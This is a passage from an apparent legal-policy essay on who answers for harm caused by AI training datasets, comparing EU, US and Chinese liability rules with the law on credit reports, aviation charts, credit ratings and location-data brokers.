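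The Chinese requirements would stop the broker from selling the archive "as is" to a developer that followed them, at least without separate assurances. They also set a test that a developer can carry out, in which people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen records and at least 96% must be free of illegal or harmful content. The test can catch a dataset with a lot of bad content but not a careful attacker. If 250 of the archive's twelve million posts are poisoned, a sample of 4,000 has only about an 8% chance of including any of them. The list of harmful content also includes political speech that the government forbids, so a seller may be vouching for a slant that another buyer would consider a fault.

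### Who answers first

Under most of these laws, an injured outsider claims first against the company closest to the finished product. The laws differ in whether, and how, the outsider can claim against the seller of the data.

| Law | Who answers first, and to whom | How it can reach the dataset's seller |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer of the AI product, to the injured person | If the dataset is a component and made the product defective |
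| American strict liability | The seller of the finished product, to the injured person | If the dataset counts as a product and was defective in itself, or the seller helped to integrate it |
| American negligence | Whoever carelessly broke a duty to the injured person | If the seller owed that person a duty |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 25 | The provider of a high-risk system, to regulators | Through a required agreement to give information and help |
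| China's corpus requirements | The company offering the AI service, to regulators | Indirectly, since a seller that can't vouch for its data loses the sale |

It makes sense for an injured customer to claim first against the developer, which is fairly easy to identify and usually gains most from the data. But if liability ended with the developer, the broker would have no reason to spend $50,000 on preventing its employee from altering posts. The broker's incentive depends on how much the developer can recover from it.

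### How a developer recovers from its supplier

Suppose the customer wins $300,000 under the Product Liability Directive, and the court has treated the archive as a component. The developer and the broker are jointly and severally liable, so she can collect the full amount from either. If she collects it from the developer, the Directive lets the developer pursue the broker under national law. If that law puts a third of the responsibility on the broker, the developer can seek $100,000.

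The Directive forbids contracts that limit what a company owes an injured person, but it generally lets companies divide the cost among themselves. As in a copyright case, a $2 million cap in the contract between the two companies could therefore leave the developer with most of the cost, and an "as is" clause might leave it with the whole cost, depending on the wording and the national law.

Under the Directive, a small company that supplies software for a larger product can agree with the buyer that the buyer won't seek repayment from it. Injured people can still claim from either company. The rule mentions only software, so a small labelling firm couldn't rely on it unless its ratings counted as software.

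If the archive isn't a component, the Directive gives the developer no claim against the broker, so it must rely largely on its contract. Standard terms like Defined.ai's would help very little, since their indemnity doesn't extend to injured callers. A developer that wants more has to negotiate an indemnity for injury claims. Reed Smith advises companies to review their indemnity and recourse clauses and to require suppliers to hand over the information needed to defend a claim.

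American law also lets one liable company seek a contribution from another, but the details vary by state. Many states have limited joint liability, so the injured person may be able to collect from each company only its own share of the damages. In those states, if the broker has no money, the injured person rather than the developer bears the loss of the broker's share.

In Europe, a developer may have to pay a customer without being able to prove which supplier was at fault. Because the customer can't examine the model, a court can presume it was defective, and she can win on that basis. The developer probably can't rely on that presumption when it makes a claim against the broker, and must prove that the archive caused the defect. If it trained on dozens of datasets and kept no record of what each contributed, it may pay the whole award and recover nothing.

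## How other data markets assign responsibility

Like AI developers, buyers in other data markets depend on records they can't fully check. Landlords and lenders buy credit reports, pilots buy charts, investors rely on credit ratings, and advertisers buy records of where people go. In all these markets, bad data has harmed people who took no part in the sale, and courts and lawmakers have responded in very different ways.

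### Credit reports and the right to dispute them

Suppose a bank wrongly tells a credit bureau, which compiles files on people's debts, that a woman missed four loan payments. A landlord buys her report and refuses to rent to her. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 American law, now gives the bank, the bureau and the landlord separate duties.

Under *§ 1681s–2* of the U.S. Code, a bank must not give a credit bureau information that it knows or has reasonable cause to believe is wrong. Reasonable cause means specific knowledge, beyond a consumer's word alone, that would give a reasonable person substantial doubts. The rule doesn't apply if the bank gives consumers an address for reporting errors. The bank must then avoid reporting information that a consumer has told it is wrong, if the information is in fact wrong. Anyone who regularly supplies information to a bureau and discovers an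 error in it must promptly send the bureau a correction.

The bureau must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. The landlord needs a lawful reason to buy the report, and if the report contributed to his refusal, he must tell the woman so and name the bureau. She can then dispute the four missed payments. Under *15 U.S.C. § 1681i*, the bureau generally has 30 days to reinvestigate, free of charge, and either record the item's correct status or delete it. The bank must investigate too, and if it finds a mistake, it must tell the other nationwide bureaus it sent the same information to.

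A consumer can't sue a bank for the original mistake of reporting inaccurate information about her to a credit bureau. Congress left government agencies to enforce the duty to report accurately, as the claimants' law firm Consumer Attorneys explains in *The Statutory Architecture of Furnisher Duties Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681s-2(b)*. She can sue only if she first disputes the item through a bureau and the bank then fails in its duty to investigate.

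A consumer can sue a credit bureau for careless procedures, but the Supreme Court limited such suits in 2021. TransUnion, one such bureau, had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, based only on first and last names. The Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages for the false alerts. It reasoned that an error that stayed in TransUnion's files had not done the kind of harm that gives someone a right to sue.

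These duties haven't made credit reports reliable. In a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 people, about a quarter found an error that might affect their credit score, and about 5% had errors serious enough that they might pay more for a loan. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 44% of participants found an error. They were volunteers, and people who suspect a problem are probably more likely to volunteer, so the higher figure doesn't show that reports got worse. Consumer lawyers have long complained that bureaus reduce a dispute to a short code, send it to the supplier and accept whatever answer comes back.

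If the same rules covered the forum archive, the research group and the labelling firm would be suppliers, the broker would be the bureau, and the developer would be the landlord. The rules would deal well with the customer complaint that the broker kept to itself. The complaint alone wouldn't prove that the archive gave bad medical advice, so the broker could keep selling it meanwhile. But the broker would have to investigate within a month, ask the research group to do the same, and correct the archive if the complaint was right. The helpline's caller couldn't sue the research group over its blocklist unless someone had first told the group about the missing posts and been ignored, which seems reasonable for a group that gives its data away.

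### A landing chart with the right numbers

In November 1964 a Bonanza Airlines plane crashed as it approached Las Vegas, killing everyone on board. The pilots were using a landing chart made by Jeppesen, an American company. Bonanza's insurer, Aetna, settled with the passengers' families and then tried to recover the money from Jeppesen.

In *Aetna Casualty and Surety Company v. Jeppesen Company*, a 1978 ruling by the federal trial court in Nevada, Judge Hall found an approach chart defective even though its figures were correct. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had supplied the figures on a form with eight columns and more than 300 words of text, and Jeppesen turned the form into two drawings, one showing the approach from above and the other from the side. The scales of the two drawings differed by a factor of five, although on most of the airline's other charts they were about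 the same. The pilots had never used this chart before, and they had to read it by a red light in a snowstorm at night. Hall put 80% of the fault on Jeppesen and 20% on the airline, which had left pilots to notice new charts for themselves.

Hall admitted that no formula could produce such percentages. He reasoned that a careless airline endangers the people on one plane at a time, while a bad chart endangers everyone who lands by it. An appeals court agreed in 1981 that the chart was a product but reversed the judgment, which voided the 80–20 split. Hall's reasoning would put more responsibility on a broker that sells one archive to three developers than on any single developer. It applies less well to AI than to aviation because one developer's model may have a hundred million users.

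The law student Reutiman (2012) points out in *Defective Information* that the appeals court didn't explain why a chart is a product. Another appeals court gave reasons in *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a case about a chart that wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at a West Virginia airport. The court said that Jeppesen mass-produced its charts and could treat accidents as a cost of production and insure against them. It suggested that data supplied under an individually tailored arrangement might not count as a product.

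### The missing arc near Cold Bay

The case most similar to a dataset's supply chain is *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985). In September 1973, a cargo plane using a Jeppesen chart flew into a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska, and all six people aboard died. The plaintiffs claimed that the government's landing procedure was unsafe, and Jeppesen argued that it had only republished the procedure accurately. The federal appeals court for the western states still held Jeppesen strictly liable. *Spatial Products* (2008), a summary on a mapping-law blog, quotes the court's reasons. Jeppesen had converted the procedure's text into a picture and represented that the chart contained all the necessary information. Under its manual, employees also had to check every procedure, so the company could have found the error and asked the government to correct it.

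Judge Futey described the source of the error in *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States*, a later dispute between Jeppesen and the government. An FAA employee had included a curved route that would have kept planes at 8,000 feet until they were lined up with the approach, but a superior deleted it before publication. The plane hit the mountain at 3,500 feet. Jeppesen had also failed to check a government booklet warning that the airport's navigation signal was unreliable at low altitudes, and it left the warning off its chart. A pilot testified for the plaintiffs that the chart was good but incomplete. Futey concluded that the jury had treated both omissions as causes, and that correcting either one would have prevented the crash.

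The same could be said of the forum archive without its posts about childbirth. Like the FAA, the research group removed something useful before publishing, and the broker resembles Jeppesen if it told buyers that the archive covered health thoroughly. The helpline's caller could therefore cite *Brocklesby* to show that an omission can be a defect and that a seller may have to pay for a defect that began with its source.

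The victims in the chart cases did receive money. Jeppesen paid about $12.8 million in 1985, and the government settled with the plaintiffs for $5 million. But Jeppesen and the government had trouble dividing the cost. Before the trial, the government had promised to reimburse Jeppesen for whatever part of the judgment was due to the FAA's design. The jury then returned a single verdict against Jeppesen without specifying whose mistake it was based on. Seventeen years after the crash, Futey was still reading the trial transcript to infer what the jurors had thought, and he had to order more evidence on each side's share. Companies that agree to split losses from a dataset should also agree on who will calculate the split and which records they will use.

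The court's use of Jeppesen's manual gives companies a reason not to adopt procedures for checking the government's data, since a company without one might have looked less able to catch the error. Ramakrishnan makes the related argument, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that the prospect of being sued discourages developers of the most advanced AI models from investigating and disclosing risks. A court could reduce the problem by asking what a competent broker would have checked, whether or not the broker being sued had a manual.

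*Negligence and Geospatial Data* (2022) recommends pure comparative negligence, a milder rule, for makers of geographic data. Each party would pay in proportion to its own fault. The article discusses a fatal gas explosion in San Bruno, California, which it traces to inaccurate records of underground pipes, and argues that the rule would divide losses fairly without discouraging data sharing. Under this rule, a research group would pay part of the loss if it filtered its archive carelessly, but not if it passed on posts nobody could have recognised as poisoned.

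### The mushroom book

In 1988 two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book. They argued that the book was like one of Jeppesen's charts, since people use both to avoid natural dangers.

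Judge Sneed (1991), writing in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* for the same appeals court that had decided *Brocklesby*, rejected the comparison. He compared a chart to a compass, which is a technical tool, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass, which he called "pure thought and expression". He thought that strict liability for words would deter people from sharing ideas, and that a special rule for instruction manuals would be impossible to confine. Putnam also had no duty to check the book's facts. It didn't have to warn readers that the book might be incomplete either, because it couldn't know which warnings to give without checking those facts.

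Reutiman finds the distinction unconvincing because the information on a chart is as intangible as the information in a book, and Jeppesen's charts included instructions for what to do after a missed approach. He would treat information sold in physical form as part of the product, then ask whether the seller owed the injured person a duty. He expects that courts would dismiss most claims at that stage. An advantage of his approach is that judges would have to discuss free speech and accident prevention openly, instead of hiding the choice in the definition of a product.

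### Is a training dataset a chart or a book?

People use a training dataset much as they use a chart. A developer buys the forum archive to run it through software and make something that works, not to read its ideas about marriage. Sneed himself suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as a product. The 50,000 rated replies are even more like a chart, because the labelling firm produced them to steer a model towards some answers and away from others.

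The archive's contents are more like the book. They are twelve million pieces of writing by people with opinions, and Sneed's worry about frightening people out of sharing ideas applies to whoever publishes them. A similar argument already appears in lawsuits against AI developers, many of which plead strict product liability. *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI*, from Middle Tennessee State University's free-speech site, says that such claims threaten speech even more than old libel suits against newspapers did. An editor can read each sentence before it runs, but a developer can't review everything a model might write, and a curator is in much the same position as the developer.

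A court also needs a standard to measure the data against. It can check a chart against the mountain, which is 4,961 feet high. No survey can establish what proportion of replies in a training dataset should tell a woman in pain to see a doctor, so the most obvious standard is what the seller said the data was for.

That suggests distinguishing datasets sold for a particular job from those offered as collections of text. The research group, which described its archive as everyday advice for researchers, should be treated like the book's publisher. A broker that advertised the same archive as a complete basis for a medical helpline would look much more like Jeppesen, which promised in its catalogue "EVERYTHING you need for a smooth transition" to landing. *Winter* allows for this, since Sneed noted that a publisher may take on a duty to check. He cited an earlier case in which the magazine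 *Good Housekeeping* had to answer for a product it had examined and given a seal of approval. A broker that certifies a dataset has done something similar.

The exception suggested in *Saloomey* would favour the labelling firm, which tailored its ratings to one order, over the broker, which sold the same archive to three customers. This would be odd, because the firm knew far more about how the developer would use the data. Reutiman objects that a custom-made item is still a product, which seems right for datasets.

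### Credit ratings as opinions

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies such as S&P and Moody's gave their highest grade to many securities built from bundles of home loans. The banks selling the securities chose and paid the agencies. They also supplied the loan data, which the agencies generally didn't verify. When borrowers defaulted in large numbers, investors who had trusted the grades lost heavily, but most had no contract with the agency.

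The credit rating agencies mainly argued that a rating is an opinion about the future, and that the American constitution protects it much as it protects a newspaper's editorial. They had some precedent. Sneed cites a 1989 case in which investors who had relied on an inaccurate S&P publication couldn't recover their losses. But in 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply the defence to ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors, and the parties later settled. In 2015 S&P, without admitting that it had broken the law, paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department and several states that it had misled investors about how independent its ratings were.

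Congress tried to make credit rating agencies more accountable in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. One provision exposed them to liability as experts when a company quoted their ratings in the documents for a public sale of securities. The agencies responded by refusing to let companies quote them. Sales of certain securities stalled because the rules required those documents to include a rating, and within days the securities regulator's staff said they wouldn't enforce that requirement. The agencies could refuse because the market couldn't function without them. A dominant seller of training data could respond to a strict new duty the same way, though developers can fall back on free corpora.

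Another provision of the Act is a more useful model for the data trade. An investor who sues a rating agency for fraud can get past the first stage by alleging facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts behind a rating, or to get independent verification of them. Since 2013, the European Union has let investors claim damages from an agency that broke certain rules intentionally or with gross negligence, if the breach affected the rating and the investor reasonably relied on that rating. Few investors seem to have won anything under either law, and companies still usually pay for the ratings of their own securities.

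An Australian case went further without any new statute. Thirteen local councils lost nearly all the money they had invested in complicated securities with S&P's top rating. In 2012 a judge found that S&P had adopted a figure for how much the market would fluctuate from the bank that created the securities, instead of calculating its own. She ruled that S&P owed the councils compensation even though they had never dealt with it, and divided the loss equally among S&P, the bank and the firm that sold the councils the securities. An appeals court largely upheld the decision in 2014.

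"High-quality text" is the dataset market's version of a top rating. Even an opinion implies that its author has some basis for it. If the broker relied on the research group's brochure when it gave the archive its highest grade, it did what S&P did with the bank's figure. If developers begin to rely on dataset auditors, the auditors should separate the grade from the facts that support it. An auditor should be free to judge that an archive is good, but should have to answer for the statement that someone read 500 of the discarded posts. An auditor that the broker chooses and pays has the same reason to be generous as the rating agencies had.

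### Brokers that must check for consent

The FTC has regulated brokers of personal data mostly through individual orders. In January 2024 it announced a settlement with X-Mode, a company that collected and sold location data precise enough to reveal visits to clinics and places of worship. X-Mode got some of the data from other companies' apps, and the FTC alleged that it hadn't verified whether those apps' users had given informed consent. The order requires X-Mode to check that each supplier obtains consent, repeat the check every year, keep records of suppliers' answers, and stop using data for which it finds no consent. In December 2024 the FTC announced a similar case against another location-data broker, Gravy Analytics, alleging that it had kept using data after learning that people hadn't consented.

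Under these orders, a broker must answer for how its source got the data and cannot claim to be a mere carrier. Brokers can meet this standard, because asking for a consent record is much easier than reading millions of entries. It is less clear whether the standard works, since an order binds only the company named in it and other brokers have to infer what the FTC expects. The X-Mode order also provided no compensation to the people whose movements the company sold.

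The broker of the forum archive would have trouble passing an X-Mode check. Members who joined in 2009 accepted terms of service that can't have mentioned language models, and the FTC warned in 2024 that a company that quietly rewrites old terms to permit new uses of data may be acting unfairly or deceptively. The broker would need better evidence of consent from the host before selling a member's account of her abortion. But consent doesn't show whether the archive is any good. A member could agree to the sale of a racist post, and the man the lender paid to recommend its loans would have consented too.

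The FTC has also ordered companies to destroy models. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, used customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the models and algorithms developed with users' photos, as well as photos and face data it shouldn't have kept. A 2022 settlement imposed the same remedy on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, for data that a diet app had collected from children without proper parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the products of its faulty face-recognition system and to tell third parties to do the same.

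Deleting the model, unlike deleting only the data, takes away the benefit of breaking the rules. But these companies had themselves collected or used the data wrongly. If a developer bought the archive in good faith and spent $30 million training on it, destroying the whole model might be a disproportionate penalty for the broker's failure to ask about consent, especially if the archive made up only 1% of the training text. It would be fairer to order the developer to go back to the last copy of the model saved before the archive was added, if one exists. Neither remedy would compensate the helpline's caller, though either might protect future callers.

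### Which fault each rule would catch

Applied to the forum archive, the rules pick out different faults and different parties.

| Market | Who answers, and to whom | On what standard | A fault it would catch in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reports | Supplier, compiler and user, mostly to regulators and partly to the consumer | Mainly reasonable care, with a duty to investigate disputes | The broker ignored a complaint |
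| Aeronautical charts | The chart's maker, to people its defects injure | Strict liability | The broker sold an archive with no childbirth posts as a basis for medical advice |
| Credit ratings | The rating agency, to investors | Recklessness in the US, gross negligence in the EU | The broker graded the archive "high-quality" without examining it |
| Location data | The reseller, to the FTC | Verified consent | The broker sold members' confessions without their agreement |

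None of the four systems would catch a selection of data that was honestly described, collected with consent and fit for its stated purpose but still taught a model to be harsh about people in debt. Credit reporting is otherwise the most complete of the four, but the comparison with it doesn't hold for this kind of fault.

A false entry in a credit file concerns one identifiable person, who knows whether she missed the payments and has a strong reason to object. The bureau can correct it by changing a line. The attitude to debt in the forum archive, however, is spread over perhaps 300,000 posts. Each may be an honest opinion, correctly copied, and deleting the one that a reader disputes leaves all the others in place.

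The people affected may not know there is anything to dispute. Suppose the helpline wrongly dismisses 12% of women who report pain and 6% of men who do. A woman who is wrongly dismissed can't tell from her own call that the helpline treats women worse. Someone would have to compare about 350 such calls from each sex to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, and only the insurer or the developer has the calls.

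A dispute process for datasets would therefore have to accept complaints about patterns in the data from people able to measure them. A patients' group, for example, might report that the filters had kept a far smaller share of posts about childbirth pain than of posts overall. To show this, the patients' group would need access to the discarded posts. The broker would have 30 days to get an answer from the research group, and would then send every customer either a corrected archive or a notice that the matter was in dispute. Developers could no longer claim to be unaware of the complaint, though they would still have to decide whether to retrain.

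The landlord's notice may be the most useful part of credit law to copy, because the woman learns from it where the bad information came from. The helpline's caller gets no such notice. To give her one, the insurer would have to name the developer's model, and the developer would have to name the archive, which summaries like OpenAI's don't do. The caller couldn't be expected to trace the fault herself, but a patients' group or a regulator with both names could take her complaint to the broker.
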